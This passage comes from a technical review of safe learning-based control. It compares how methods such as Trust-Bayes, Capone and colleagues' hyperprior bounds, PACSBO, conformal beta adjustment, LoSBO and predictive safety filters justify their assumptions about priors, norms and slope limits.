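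Yuan and Doan trained on 2,000 functions with a target coverage of 90% and then tested on 10,000 new ones. The functions do not come from a GP. About half have large, slow swings, the rest have small, fast ones, and all have a curved trend.

| | Likelihood alone | Trust-Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before any data | 63.0% | 99.6% |
| Coverage after 20 measurements | 70.8% | 99.9% |
| Mean squared error after 20 measurements | 125 | 91 |

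Fitting the prior by likelihood alone made it overconfident, even with data from 2,000 past systems. Trust-Bayes corrected the overconfidence but exceeded the target, so its intervals were wider than the task required.

Its coverage is an average over functions and points, but safety requires the whole function to lie within the bounds. An average coverage of 99.6% could mean that 40% of functions leave the bounds, each at 1% of points.

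Yuan and Doan also derive a lower limit on the true coverage. With n past functions, m test points on each and a measured coverage of ĉ, the limit is

$$(1-2\gamma)\left[\hat c-\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}}\,\right]$$

for the best choice of γ between 0 and 0.5. More test points per function hardly help, because the term that depends on n alone remains. Even if every interval contained its test point, 2,000 functions with 100 points each would give a limit of only 95%. A limit of 99% would take about 60,000 functions.

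The derivation treats the prior as fixed, but Trust-Bayes chooses the prior using the same data. This hardly mattered in the experiment, because the prior had only three adjustable numbers and the coverage held on the new functions. A large neural network could fit the test points themselves, so its prior needs to be tested on systems not used in training.

### How many systems a test needs

Lew and colleagues propose checking the capacity and calibration assumptions on held-out data and, if the intervals are too narrow, rescaling them by a common factor (temperature scaling). They do not report the prior's coverage on held-out systems.

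In a simulator, the check could proceed as follows. For each held-out system, the engineer measures g densely and fits the last-layer weights θ. Any error that remains shows a lack of capacity, which rescaling cannot cure. The engineer then calculates how far the weights lie from the prior mean,

$$s=(\theta-\bar\theta_0)^\top\Lambda_0(\theta-\bar\theta_0)/\sigma^2 ,$$

and counts a miss if s exceeds the chi-squared quantile for any state variable.

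Suppose the prior misses a share p of all systems. The probability that n independent test systems contain no miss is $(1-p)^n$. For p = 1% and n = 299 this is 4.95%, so 299 systems without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. The table shows how many test systems are needed for different miss rates, and how many are needed if one miss occurs.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Systems needed with no miss | Systems needed with one miss |
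|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The arm's failure budget allows 5% for errors in the prior, so 59 simulated arms without a miss in any of the six state variables would be enough.

Real systems are much scarcer. In 2020, Wu compared ALPaCA with GP priors on three artificial problems with 20 training tasks each, and on data from five calibration sessions of an X-ray laser. The actual coverage of ALPaCA's intervals differed from their nominal coverage by 7 to 11 percentage points on average, and GPs with a squared exponential kernel did about as well. With so few systems, even a perfect record proves little, because five held-out systems without a miss are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

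The systems must be independent. Testing one robot with three hundred payloads samples the variation between payloads, but provides only one sample of the variation between robots.

Rescaling does not require extra systems. The engineer can set the limit on s to the largest value found among the n held-out systems. The probability that more than a share p of all systems exceed this limit is again at most $(1-p)^n$, so 299 systems are enough both to choose the limit and to justify it. An engineer who instead tries ten priors on the same systems and keeps one that passes has ten chances for a prior to pass by luck, and needs 528 systems without a miss to restore 95% confidence.

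### When the new system comes from elsewhere

All these numbers hold only if the new system comes from the same population as the test systems. Simulating 299 systems takes little effort, but they all come from the simulator's population. If the simulator leaves out friction, every test system lacks it. The engineer still needs to allow for the gap between simulation and reality, and only real machines can provide evidence for how large that allowance should be.

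If the mix of familiar systems changes but no kind becomes more than twice as common as in the test, the failure rate can at most double, from 1% to 2%. The test sets no such limit for novel payloads, because it included nothing like them. If 5% of jobs involve novel payloads and the prior fails for all of them, the overall failure rate rises to about 6%.

Some novel payloads differ only in degree, such as a load of 80 kg when the heaviest in training brought the robot to 60 kg. Training on a wider range can cover them, but it makes the robot's first movements more cautious. A half-full tank of water differs in kind because the water keeps moving after the robot has stopped. The next state therefore no longer depends only on the robot's present state and input, and no fixed set of weights can describe it. Wang and colleagues included one case outside their training range, an obstacle of radius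 1.2 when the training radii went up to 1.0. Their controller handled it, but one simulated case of a slightly larger circle is little evidence about payloads that differ in kind.

A worn part takes a machine out of the tested population even when its task looks the same. Tests on 299 motors give no information about motors after years of use unless the sample includes old ones. Wear during operation also violates the assumption that the true weights are constant. Suppose the cart's motor weakens steadily from b = 2.0 to 1.6 over 1,000 steps, with commands of ±0.2, the same noise and prior spread as before, and a prior now centred on 2. The regression weighs old and new measurements equally, so it ends with an estimate of about 1.80 and a stated uncertainty of 0.03. Although the prior was right at the start, the lower end of the final interval is 0.17 above the true value. Lew and colleagues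 leave changes during operation, such as a gas tank emptying or a payload changing, to future work, and they expect these to require a new safety analysis.

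## Can the prior be corrected during exploration?

An engineer who cannot test a prior on hundreds of similar machines can still use measurements from the new machine itself. These improve the estimate of the dynamics through regression, but the width of the bounds also depends on the norm limit B and the kernel's hyperparameters (its lengthscale and variance). Many controllers keep these fixed, including the one in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026). *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assume that the designer knows the norm or a limit on it.

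Several methods try to correct these numbers during the run. Each of them still needs something to be right before the first risky action.

### Why the best fit misleads early on

The obvious correction is to refit the hyperparameters after every measurement by maximizing the marginal likelihood. For measurements y with noise variance λ, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\, y^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac12 \ln\det(K+\lambda I).$$

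The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalizes flexible kernels. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain that this works if the likelihood has a sharp peak. With little data, the likelihood often has no such peak, because short and long lengthscales explain the measurements about equally well.

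Suppose two noise-free trials, 0.5 apart, gave values of 1 and 0.8, and the prior variance is 1. The likelihood is highest for a lengthscale of about 2.5, but a lengthscale of 0.75 has half that likelihood. With a safety threshold of 0 and β = 2, settings count as safe up to 1.05 beyond the lower measurement under the best-fit lengthscale, but up to only 0.32 beyond it under a lengthscale of 0.75. If the function is a random draw from the GP with the shorter lengthscale, a trial at the edge of the larger range is unsafe about 45% of the time.

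### The shortest plausible lengthscale

Capone and colleagues therefore replace the best fit with a range. They start from a probability distribution over the lengthscale, called a hyperprior, and update it with the measurements by Bayes' rule. They then choose limits ℓ′ and ℓ″ that contain the lengthscale with probability at least 1 − δ, and compute the uncertainty from the shortest lengthscale in the range, ℓ′. Their key inequality states that for every ℓ between the limits,

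$$\sigma_{\ell}(x)\le\gamma\,\sigma_{\ell'}(x),\qquad \gamma^2=\prod_i \frac{\ell''_i}{\ell'_i},$$

where i runs over the inputs of the function. Suppose that for each fixed lengthscale, a multiple $\sqrt{\beta(\ell)}$ of the standard deviation gives a valid joint bound with probability 1 − ρ. Then for a prediction $\mu_{\ell_0}$ made with any lengthscale in the range,

$$|f(x)-\mu_{\ell_0}(x)|\le\gamma\Big(\max_{\ell}\sqrt{\beta(\ell)}+\frac{2\|y\|}{\sigma_n}\Big)\,\sigma_{\ell'}(x)$$

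holds for all x together with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ). Here $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The term with ‖y‖ covers the differences between the predictions that different lengthscales would make.

In the example with two trials, a uniform hyperprior from 0.1 to 5 gives a 95% range for the lengthscale of about 0.44 to 4.8, so the controller would be more cautious than with either lengthscale considered above. But if the hyperprior ran only from 1 to 5, the range could never start below 1, however the machine behaved. Capone and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it needs no limits on the hyperparameters in advance, but the uniform hyperpriors in their experiments do impose limits, although very wide ones.

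Before any measurement, the range comes from the hyperprior alone. The lengthscale does not matter yet, because without data the GP's standard deviation equals s everywhere. The first bound therefore depends on the hyperprior for the variance, which the method handles in the same way. The lengthscale starts to matter once there is one measurement to extrapolate from.

The full theorem gives bounds that are too wide to use. Suppose there are ten measurements of size 1, taken far apart, with noise of 0.1, a lengthscale range from 0.5 to 2 and $\sqrt\beta = 2$. The multiplier is then about 130, so even at a measured point the bound extends about 13 to either side of the prediction. For one of the paper's data sets, which has 21 inputs, γ alone would be about 1,450 if the upper lengthscale limit for each input were twice the lower one.

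Capone and colleagues therefore set the whole scaling factor to 2 in their experiments. Their formula takes the square root of this factor, so the bounds extend about 1.4 standard deviations on each side, and a normally distributed error would fall outside them 16% of the time. The experiments therefore test the choice of lengthscale, not the theorem. The table shows the share of test points outside the bounds.

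| Data set and number of measurements | Shortest plausible lengthscale | Best fit | Average over hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | not computed |
| Boston house prices, 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Wine quality, 200 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The improvement on the robot arm is very large, and the best fit was still almost completely wrong there with 10,000 measurements. But on the house prices, all three methods got worse with more data, possibly because more data narrow both the range of lengthscales and the standard deviation, even if the kernel is wrong in some other way. The test points were also chosen at random, whereas an exploring controller seeks out the places where its bound is most optimistic.

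Capone and colleagues also simulated a one-joint, motor-driven robot arm, using only ten measurements from a gentle oscillating input. Their controller pushes harder where the model is less certain. In 100 runs from random starting states, it reached the desired tracking accuracy, while the same controller with either of the other two models did not. But the theorem behind this controller guarantees only that the tracking error eventually falls below the chosen limit, so the error can be any size at first. The ten measurements also had to be collected safely.

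The guarantee is also Bayesian, so it holds on average over functions drawn from the assumed GPs, like the intervals that were right for most carts but wrong for the one with a strong motor. Capone and colleagues see no direct equivalent for a fixed function with a bounded norm, which they regard as an argument for the Bayesian view. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion and recommends non-Bayesian bounds where a robust safety guarantee is required. The second position is more convincing for a single expensive machine.

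### Estimating the norm with invented functions

Non-Bayesian bounds need an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, but measurements alone give only a lower limit. The algorithm in *PACSBO* gets an upper limit from data by comparing the unknown function with random weighted sums of kernel functions, whose norms it can calculate.

The algorithm sets the first coefficients of each random function to fit the measurements, up to noise, and draws the others at random from a range the designer chooses. A neural network proposes a norm limit, and the algorithm checks whether this limit is at least the average norm of the random functions plus a margin for sampling error. If the check keeps failing, the algorithm multiplies the limit by a safety factor the user has chosen.

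As measurements accumulate, the random functions can vary less. In an example with a true norm of 1, the limit had to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

The statistical guarantee assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least the norm of the true function. With 5,000 random functions and an allowed error probability of 10%, the sampling margin is less than 2% of the range of possible norms. Generating more functions would make the average more precise but would give no further evidence that the machine's true function resembles them.

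In one simulation, the designers deliberately made the random functions much too smooth. SafeOpt, which assumed a norm of 0.4 when the true norm was 2, ran an unsafe trial, while the new algorithm stayed safe. The neural network probably prevented the failure, but no theorem covers its predictions. The algorithm also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced on the end of a rotating arm, in 15 trials without a failure.

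The safety proof for the successor algorithm in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, discards those with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as its limit. With the paper's settings, it can discard nearly 80, which puts the limit at about the 92nd percentile. This resembles setting a limit from held-out systems, as in the previous section, except that a program generates these systems.

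The designer's choices for the random functions therefore replace the choice of B. The paper notes that with 500 bumps and coefficients between −1 and 1, the norm could reach 500, but only if all the bumps coincided and all the coefficients were 1. Random coefficients mostly cancel, and the expected squared norm is 500/3, so a typical function has a norm of about 13 while there are few measurements. Halving the range of the coefficients would halve that norm. A neural network can raise the limit, but its training functions had norms of at most 30. If the true norm were 50, the first limit would almost certainly be too low.

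The estimate fell below the true norm for two of the 200 test functions, well within the 10% that the settings allow. But the true norms were all between 1 and 10, below the typical norm of the random functions, so the test did not include the dangerous case, in which the true norm is above the typical one.

If the first limit is too low, later data cannot correct it, because the safety proof requires the algorithm to keep the smallest limit found so far. New data can only lower the limit, just as elimination can only remove models. Each new estimate also adds to the risk that the limit is too low. If each of ten estimates had an independent 10% chance of being too low, the smallest would be too low 65% of the time. The paper gives the risk as 10% for the whole run, but its proof takes this figure from a single trial, which is not valid when the algorithm keeps the minimum.

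The first trial is safe regardless of the estimated norm, because the algorithm chooses it from the initial safe set. The estimate first matters on the second trial, when the algorithm has hardly any data.

Estimating the norm still works better in practice than guessing it. On the test function with norm 5, SafeOpt was unsafe with one guess and too cautious with another, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. The new algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around each trial. These are often lower than the norm over the whole range, so they permit larger steps.

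In a harder test, the researchers trained a policy for each of six simulated robots, changed the physics, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander, and let the algorithm adjust the policy. It improved performance on all six robots, including one with eight parameters, without an unsafe trial. It also ran 30 safe trials on the real Furuta pendulum. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption amounts to a prior on the function and that the method is "essentially" in the Bayesian setting.

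One of the researchers behind both algorithms later helped develop a norm estimate with a firmer basis. The method in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) measures a function on finer and finer grids and calculates the norm of the smoothest function that fits the measurements on each grid. These norms rise toward the true norm at a predictable rate, so a curve fitted to them gives an estimate of the true norm. For a sine wave with a true norm of 64.69, the algorithm meant to give an upper limit returned 65.03. In one other case, its limit was too low by about 0.002%.

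The method needs noise-free measurements at up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two, and it must be safe to measure across the whole range. It suits tasks such as replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation, where a computer can evaluate the original controller anywhere without risk. During safe exploration, the controller cannot measure outside the safe region, where the function may be steepest.

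### Widening the bounds after a failure

Zhang and colleagues leave the kernel and the norm alone and adjust β according to how often trials turn out to be unsafe. Their method uses online conformal prediction, which corrects a model's intervals using a running record of its errors. They allow a share α of the T trials to be unsafe. Let $e_t$ be 1 if trial t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The algorithm tracks an excess

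$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha'),\qquad \alpha'=\frac{1}{T-1}\Big(T\alpha-1-\frac{1-a_1}{\eta}\Big),$$

where η sets how strongly it reacts. It then chooses β so that a normally distributed error would stay within β standard deviations with probability $a_t$. If the excess is 0 or less, β is 0. If it is 1 or more, β is infinite, and only the initial safe set remains available.

Suppose T = 50, α = 30% and η = 2, as in one of their experiments, and the user starts with an excess of 0.95.

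| Situation | Excess | β |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| After one safe trial | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| After two safe trials | below 0 | 0 |
| After an unsafe first trial | 2.38 | infinite for three trials |
| After those three trials | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The rule uses its allowance of failures by design. After two safe trials, it uses the mean prediction alone. Even after an accident and three trials in the initial safe set, it is only half as cautious as it was at the start.

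The proof needs no assumption about the constraint function. Since no unsafe trial can occur while the excess is 1 or more, the excess never rises above $1+\eta(1-\alpha')$. Summing the updates shows that the final excess equals $a_1+\eta(V-\alpha' T)$, where V is the number of unsafe trials. Together, these give V ≤ αT. With noisy measurements, the algorithm also counts a trial as unsafe if its measurement is within a small margin above the threshold. For 25 trials, normal noise and 90% reliability, this margin is about 2.6 noise standard deviations.

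The guarantee limits the total number of failures in a run but does not protect the first trial, where the user chooses β. In the example, failures could come on trials 1, 5 and 8, and many safe trials would allow several failures in a row afterwards. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any target above zero, but the proof requires that α′ not be negative. The target must therefore allow slightly more than one failure per run. No feedback rule could avoid this, because only a failed trial shows that the first β was too small.

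In their experiment with a lengthscale three times too long, the method stayed within its 30% target throughout. By the 20th trial it had reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt after 25 trials. In 2026, *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* restated the same update rule and kind of target.

Correcting the prior during exploration makes sense when a failure does little harm and the next trial can start afresh, as with a disappointing film recommendation. But a robot that breaks on its first trial cannot return to the initial safe set for later trials.

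### Starting bold and becoming cautious

Ordinary Bayesian optimization has a simpler remedy for unknown hyperparameters. The algorithm of Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, gradually shortens the lengthscale and raises the norm limit,

$$\ell_t=\frac{\ell_0}{g(t)},\qquad B_t=b(t)\,B_0,$$

where g and b grow without limit. The range of functions the model allows keeps growing until it includes the true one. If g and b grow slowly enough, the average loss compared with the best setting approaches zero, even though the algorithm never learns the true lengthscale or norm.

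Safe exploration needs bounds that hold before any data is collected, but this algorithm's bounds are narrowest relative to the truth when it has the least data, because it starts with a lengthscale as long as the whole search range and a norm limit of 1. A poor early trial only loses the algorithm some reward, which later trials make up for. The theory does not identify when the model has become flexible enough, so a controller could not wait for that point before acting.

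Starting with a short lengthscale and lengthening it later would be safer at first. But lengthening it would require evidence that the function is smooth in places the controller has not visited, and the controller has no data from those places.

Later work on this idea has not turned it into a safety method either. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) tries several lengthscales side by side and selects among them by comparing limits on their accumulated loss. It uses shorter lengthscales less often because their limits grow faster. This is efficient when only reward matters, but a safe method would have to use the short lengthscales until it had good reason to exclude them.

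### Which starting assumption is easiest to defend?

An engineer can check the assumptions of the conformal method more directly than those of the other methods. Months of normal operation can show that the initial settings are safe, and the machine's owner can say whether a few failures are acceptable. If they are not, the method is ruled out before the first trial.

Where failures are unacceptable, a hyperprior is easier to defend than a distribution of random functions. A lengthscale describes how far a gain can change before performance changes noticeably, and an engineer may have seen this on similar machines. Data from those machines can support the lower end of the range, although a few machines provide little evidence about the rare one that reacts much more sharply. The multiplier remains a problem because the value the theorem requires is impractical and the value used in the experiments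 has no guarantee.

The number of bumps in a random function and the range of their coefficients do not correspond to any property of the machine. An engineer could compare the norms of the random functions with those of functions fitted to earlier machines, but the fitted norms are only lower limits on the norms of the true functions. The successor to PACSBO is therefore still a heuristic. It is better than guessing a norm and has given encouraging results on simulated robots and one real pendulum, but its safety percentage is only as credible as the choice of random functions. LoSBO, by Fiedler and colleagues, avoids the problem because its safety does not depend on a norm.

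## Can safety rest on a simpler assumption than the full model?

SafeOpt uses its GP both to decide which trials are safe and to choose the most informative of them, although only a mistake in the first decision can break the machine. Fiedler and colleagues therefore separate the two tasks in LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization). LoSBO still uses the GP to choose what to measure, but safety depends on two bounds that the engineer supplies, L on how fast the measured quantity can change with the parameters and E on the measurement noise.

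### The safety rule and its proof

Let f(x) be the quantity that must stay at or above $J_{\min}$ when the machine runs with parameters x. Trial t uses parameters $x_t$ from the current safe set $S_{t-1}$ and gives the measurement $y_t = f(x_t)+\varepsilon_t$. The safe set then grows to

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{x \in D : y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge J_{\min}\}.$$

The original SafeOpt also subtracts L times the distance, but from the GP's lower bound instead of $y_t - E$. LoSBO therefore drops the assumption of a norm limit and adds only a hard limit on the noise.

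The proof takes a few lines. Assume that $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$ for all parameters and that $|\varepsilon_t| \le E$ in every trial. All points in the initial safe set $S_0$ are safe by assumption. If all points in $S_{t-1}$ are safe, then any point x that the rule adds satisfies

$$f(x) \ge f(x_t) - L\,d(x_t,x) = y_t - \varepsilon_t - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge J_{\min}.$$

So all points in $S_t$ are safe too, and by induction the algorithm never makes an unsafe trial. If the assumptions hold, the guarantee is certain, with no failure probability δ. Fiedler and colleagues note that the argument is well known in system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models from measurements.

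Menn and colleagues tuned a self-driving car's steering controller with a version of LoSBO extended to several constraints. One of their safety scores is 2 metres minus the car's largest sideways deviation from its planned path during a lap, and it must not fall below 0. For example, if the measured deviation is 0.9 metres, the score is 1.1. With E = 0.1 and L = 4, on a parameter scale from 0 to 1, the rule certifies every setting within (1.1 − 0.1)/4 = 0.25 of the tested one. With L = 10, the distance is only 0.10. If the engineer assumes L = 4 but the true limit is 10, a certified setting could take the car 3.5 metres off its path.

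Anyone implementing the extension should follow its proof rather than its printed rule. The printed rule applies the latest measurement to every setting already in the safe set, so it could certify settings far from the one tested. The proof uses only the distance from the tested setting.

### What the GP no longer decides

LoSBO's safety proof does not use the GP's mean or standard deviation, so the function does not have to belong to the kernel's RKHS. An engineer can also fix β at 2, change it during the run or refit the kernel after every trial. As in the earlier example, two equal measurements can push the fitted lengthscale to infinity, and a program that relied on the GP for safety would then certify every setting as safe. In LoSBO, the same fit only leads to uninformative trials.

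The freedom to refit the kernel does not always improve tuning. In Menn and colleagues' simulations, refitting made the results more variable, and it also made them worse when the algorithm waited for each lap's result before choosing the next setting.

The noise limit E now matters more. If the noise is normally distributed, no finite E is certain to hold. Only measurements that are too high can do harm, since one that is too low just reduces the number of settings that can be certified. For 30 trials and a standard deviation of 0.01, setting E to 0.035 keeps the probability of a harmful error below 1%.

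False alarms can also occur when E equals the noise bound. With noise of up to 0.01, a setting 0.005 above the threshold may give a measurement 0.005 below it, and the operator may stop the machine needlessly. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest doubling E where false alarms are a serious problem. Every newly certified setting is then at least 0.01 above the threshold, so noise cannot push its measurement below the threshold.

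### LoSBO against SafeOpt with derived bounds

In their 2024 experiments, Fiedler and colleagues also ran LoSBO on the 100 functions they had used to test SafeOpt with the derived β and the correct norm. Each run had 20 trials, with noise of up to 0.01. LoSBO used β = 2 and E = 0.02.

| | SafeOpt with correct norm | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started | 30.40% | 0.018% |
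| Final performance | 82.45% | 90.90% |

LoSBO also finished slightly ahead of the version of SafeOpt that fixes β at 2. It kept its lead over the version with derived bounds on rougher functions from a Matérn kernel, and when the GP's lengthscale was four times too long or five times too short, although the short lengthscale slowed both algorithms considerably.

Fiedler and colleagues attribute LoSBO's lead over SafeOpt to its optimistic β = 2, which no longer endangers safety. The hard noise limit probably also contributes. With a kernel variance of 1, SafeOpt's lower bound after one trial is about 1.03 below its prediction, although the noise cannot exceed 0.01. LoSBO gets its lower bound by subtracting only 0.02 from the measurement. SafeOpt's bound has to allow for noise without a hard limit. Comparing LoSBO with a version of SafeOpt that used the limit would be fairer.

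The experiments did not test what happens when L is too small. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the known test functions, which an engineer cannot do for an unknown machine. The lack of violations therefore confirms the proof but is no evidence that engineers can choose L correctly.

### More than three parameters

LoSBO and SafeOpt search a grid of settings, which soon becomes too large as parameters are added. With 20 values per parameter, three parameters give 8,000 settings and ten give about ten trillion.

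Fiedler and colleagues avoid the grid with a variant called LoS-GP-UCB. Each measurement certifies as safe a ball around the tested setting, with radius $(y_t-E-J_{\min})/L$. Within each ball, a standard local search from several starting points looks for the highest value of $\mu_t(x)+\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$, which is large where performance is promising or uncertain. The best point found across all the balls becomes the next trial. Every trial still lies in the safe set, so the same proof applies.

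On functions of one parameter, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with derived bounds. Fiedler and colleagues also tested it on functions with two, six and ten parameters. They report excellent performance, but in these tests they compared it only with random search, which is a low standard.

### Tests on a car

In 2025, Menn and colleagues followed up the 2024 simulations with tests of the extended LoSBO on a real car. Besides the limit on sideways deviation, they required that the car turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways disturbance of 1 metre. Their algorithm selected the next setting during the current lap, so the car did not have to stop. The algorithm used only completed laps to determine which settings were safe.

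The first test tuned one parameter and improved the tracking score by 70% in 15 trials. The second tuned three parameters and improved on its starting setting by about 28% in 13 trials. Neither test violated a constraint. In simulation, the version of SafeOpt for several constraints also had no violations in 100 runs of each experiment, so these results do not show that LoSBO is safer in practice.

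During the tests on the car, the algorithm received some false measurements because of communication faults. Menn and colleagues regard the good outcome as a sign of robustness. But the proof does not cover measurement errors larger than E, so the guarantee may not have applied in those trials.

### What LoSBO gives up

For suitable kernels, SafeOpt has been proven to eventually find the best setting it can safely reach. The proof relies on the safe set growing as the GP intervals narrow, so it does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some unusual functions properly, although they did not see this in their experiments. They suggest adjusting β if exploration is poor.

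Adjusting β cannot help in some cases. Suppose the noise is at most 0.01, E = 0.02, and the only starting setting has a true value less than 0.01 above the threshold. No measurement there can exceed the threshold by 0.02, so LoSBO never certifies a new setting, however often it repeats the trial. SafeOpt's interval narrows with each repeated measurement, so it could average out the noise.

A single L for the whole range can also make exploration slow. Suppose a controller parameter a determines how quickly a machine returns to rest, with $x_{k+1}=ax_k$. Starting from $x_0=1$, the sum of squared deviations is $1/(1-a^2)$, and the engineer considers the machine safe if this sum is at most 10. The safe settings between 0 and 1 are those up to a = 0.949. The sum rises by only 1.8 per unit of a at a = 0.5, but by 190 at the edge of the safe region.

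With L = 190, a noise-free trial at a = 0.5 certifies settings only up to 0.046 away, a tenth of the distance to the edge. If each new trial is at the upper end of the certified range, it takes ten trials to certify a = 0.9. An engineer who knows that the cost rises more slowly near the start could use a smaller L there, and the proof would still work if that L held everywhere between the tested setting and the new one.

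Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that a very conservative L hinders exploration, just as a very conservative norm limit does. They consider this unavoidable with any numerical assumption made in advance.

### Can engineers state a slope limit more reliably than a norm?

L must be right before the first trial outside the initial safe set. Methods exist for estimating it from data, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that the measurements they need must already be safe. Data also give only a lower limit on the steepest slope, as they do for the norm. Suppose two laps of the car, at settings 0.1 apart, gave scores of 1.1 and 0.9, with noise of up to 0.1 in each. The average slope between the settings could be anything from 0 to 4, and the slope elsewhere could be higher.

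Menn and colleagues therefore also relied on judgement. For the simulations, they combined a grid of test points with knowledge of the controller, and set L to 10 for the sideways deviation and 3 for the turning rate. For the real car, they used expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations. They set the limit for the sideways deviation to 4 for one parameter and 10 for three, and the limit for the turning rate to 1.5 in both cases, half its value in the simulations. The lower limit for the turning rate may have been justified, but the trials on the car could not prove it, because a limit can be too low without causing a violation.

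*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant L is "similarly nontrivial" to estimating an RKHS norm. This is fair if the estimate has to come from data, but an engineer may have other evidence about slopes. L has units that are easy to interpret, such as metres of deviation per unit of gain, and corresponds to the sensitivity that engineers already study in simulations and on similar machines. Unlike the RKHS norm, L does not depend on the choice of kernel.

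L has another advantage near instability, where performance can become very steep. In the example above, the cost grows without limit as a approaches 1, so no finite L is valid for the whole range. But if f is continuous, LoSBO needs the slope limit to hold only inside the safe region. If the rule certified an unsafe setting, f would have to fall to the threshold somewhere on the line from the tested setting to the unsafe one. It would then have fallen faster than L allows while still in the safe region, which contradicts the assumption. L = 190 is therefore enough, even though f is steeper outside the safe region. The RKHS norm depends on the function's behaviour over the whole range, including settings that the machine must never try.

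These are good reasons to prefer a slope limit to a norm limit for controller tuning. An engineer can still set the slope limit L too low, but colleagues can check it against physics and simulations, which is hardly possible for a norm limit.

### From tuning to dynamics

Fiedler and colleagues (2025) argue that slope and noise limits suit control because engineers in the field already use both. They suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge the assumptions in each application. However, their proposal is for tuning an existing controller. Each trial is a complete run that gives one score, so the algorithm does not have to predict the states during the run.

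A slope limit can also bound the dynamics themselves. If the system moved to the state x′ from a measured pair of state and input, then from another pair at distance d it moves to a state within E + Ld of x′. The slope limit is then part of the prior model, as the cap on the cart's motor strength is, rather than a substitute for it.

Planning several steps ahead is harder because errors can grow with every step. To slow this growth, *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) samples possible dynamics and applies the Lipschitz limit only to the noise and the small uncertainty that the samples leave. But it relies on a GP, so it brings back the assumptions that LoSBO removes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* also assumes valid GP bounds, along with a Lipschitz limit. If the limit is derived from the GP assumptions,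 it offers no independent protection when they are wrong.

The 2026 method of Yang and colleagues is closer to LoSBO, since it uses a Lipschitz limit on the dynamics without a GP. It still needs a valid initial model that allows at least some safe actions. In their cart-like system, this model could be quite vague. When they increased the radius of the initial sets of possible next states from 1 to 10, the algorithm still found the whole feasible zone, but took 11 rounds instead of 3.

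The slope limit L, however, had to be close to the true value, since exploration almost stopped when L rose from 1.90 to 2.00. The grid may exaggerate this drop because its states are whole numbers. For two states one grid step apart, a limit of 2.00 allows next states exactly two steps apart, which 1.90 excludes.

A vaguer initial model also hurt the algorithm's performance on the pendulum, where increasing the radius from 3 to 4 reduced the share of the zone it found from 52% to 10%. A slope limit can therefore make up for a vague initial model in some systems, but in others the controller still needs a fairly precise one.

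## Can a trusted fallback policy supply the safety?

An engineer who cannot say how a machine responds to every input may still know one cautious way to run it. Several methods use this prior knowledge as a fallback policy and let a second policy explore. The fallback takes over whenever the controller cannot certify that the exploring policy's next action is safe. These methods still need a prior model, because the controller has to predict whether the fallback could rescue the machine after that action, and at the start it has only the prior model to predict with.

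### A filter between the learner and the machine

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a predictive safety filter. Like Koller and colleagues' controller, it always keeps a backup plan that ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe. But it leaves the exploration to any learning program, or even to a human driver, and only checks and corrects the proposed inputs. Each step works as follows:

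1. The learning program proposes an input $u_L$.
2. The filter looks for a backup plan of N steps that stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set. The plan's first input should be as close to $u_L$ as possible.
3. If a plan can begin with $u_L$ itself, the proposal passes unchanged. Otherwise, the machine receives the first input of the closest plan.
4. If there is no such plan, the filter looks for a shorter one, which exists as long as the last successful plan has not run out. After that, the known controller takes over.

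In symbols, the second step solves

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u_L - v_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_{i+1}=f(\mu_i,v_i;\bar\theta),\;\; \mu_i\in\bar X_i,\;\; v_i\in\bar U_i,\;\; \mu_N\in\bar S_N .$$

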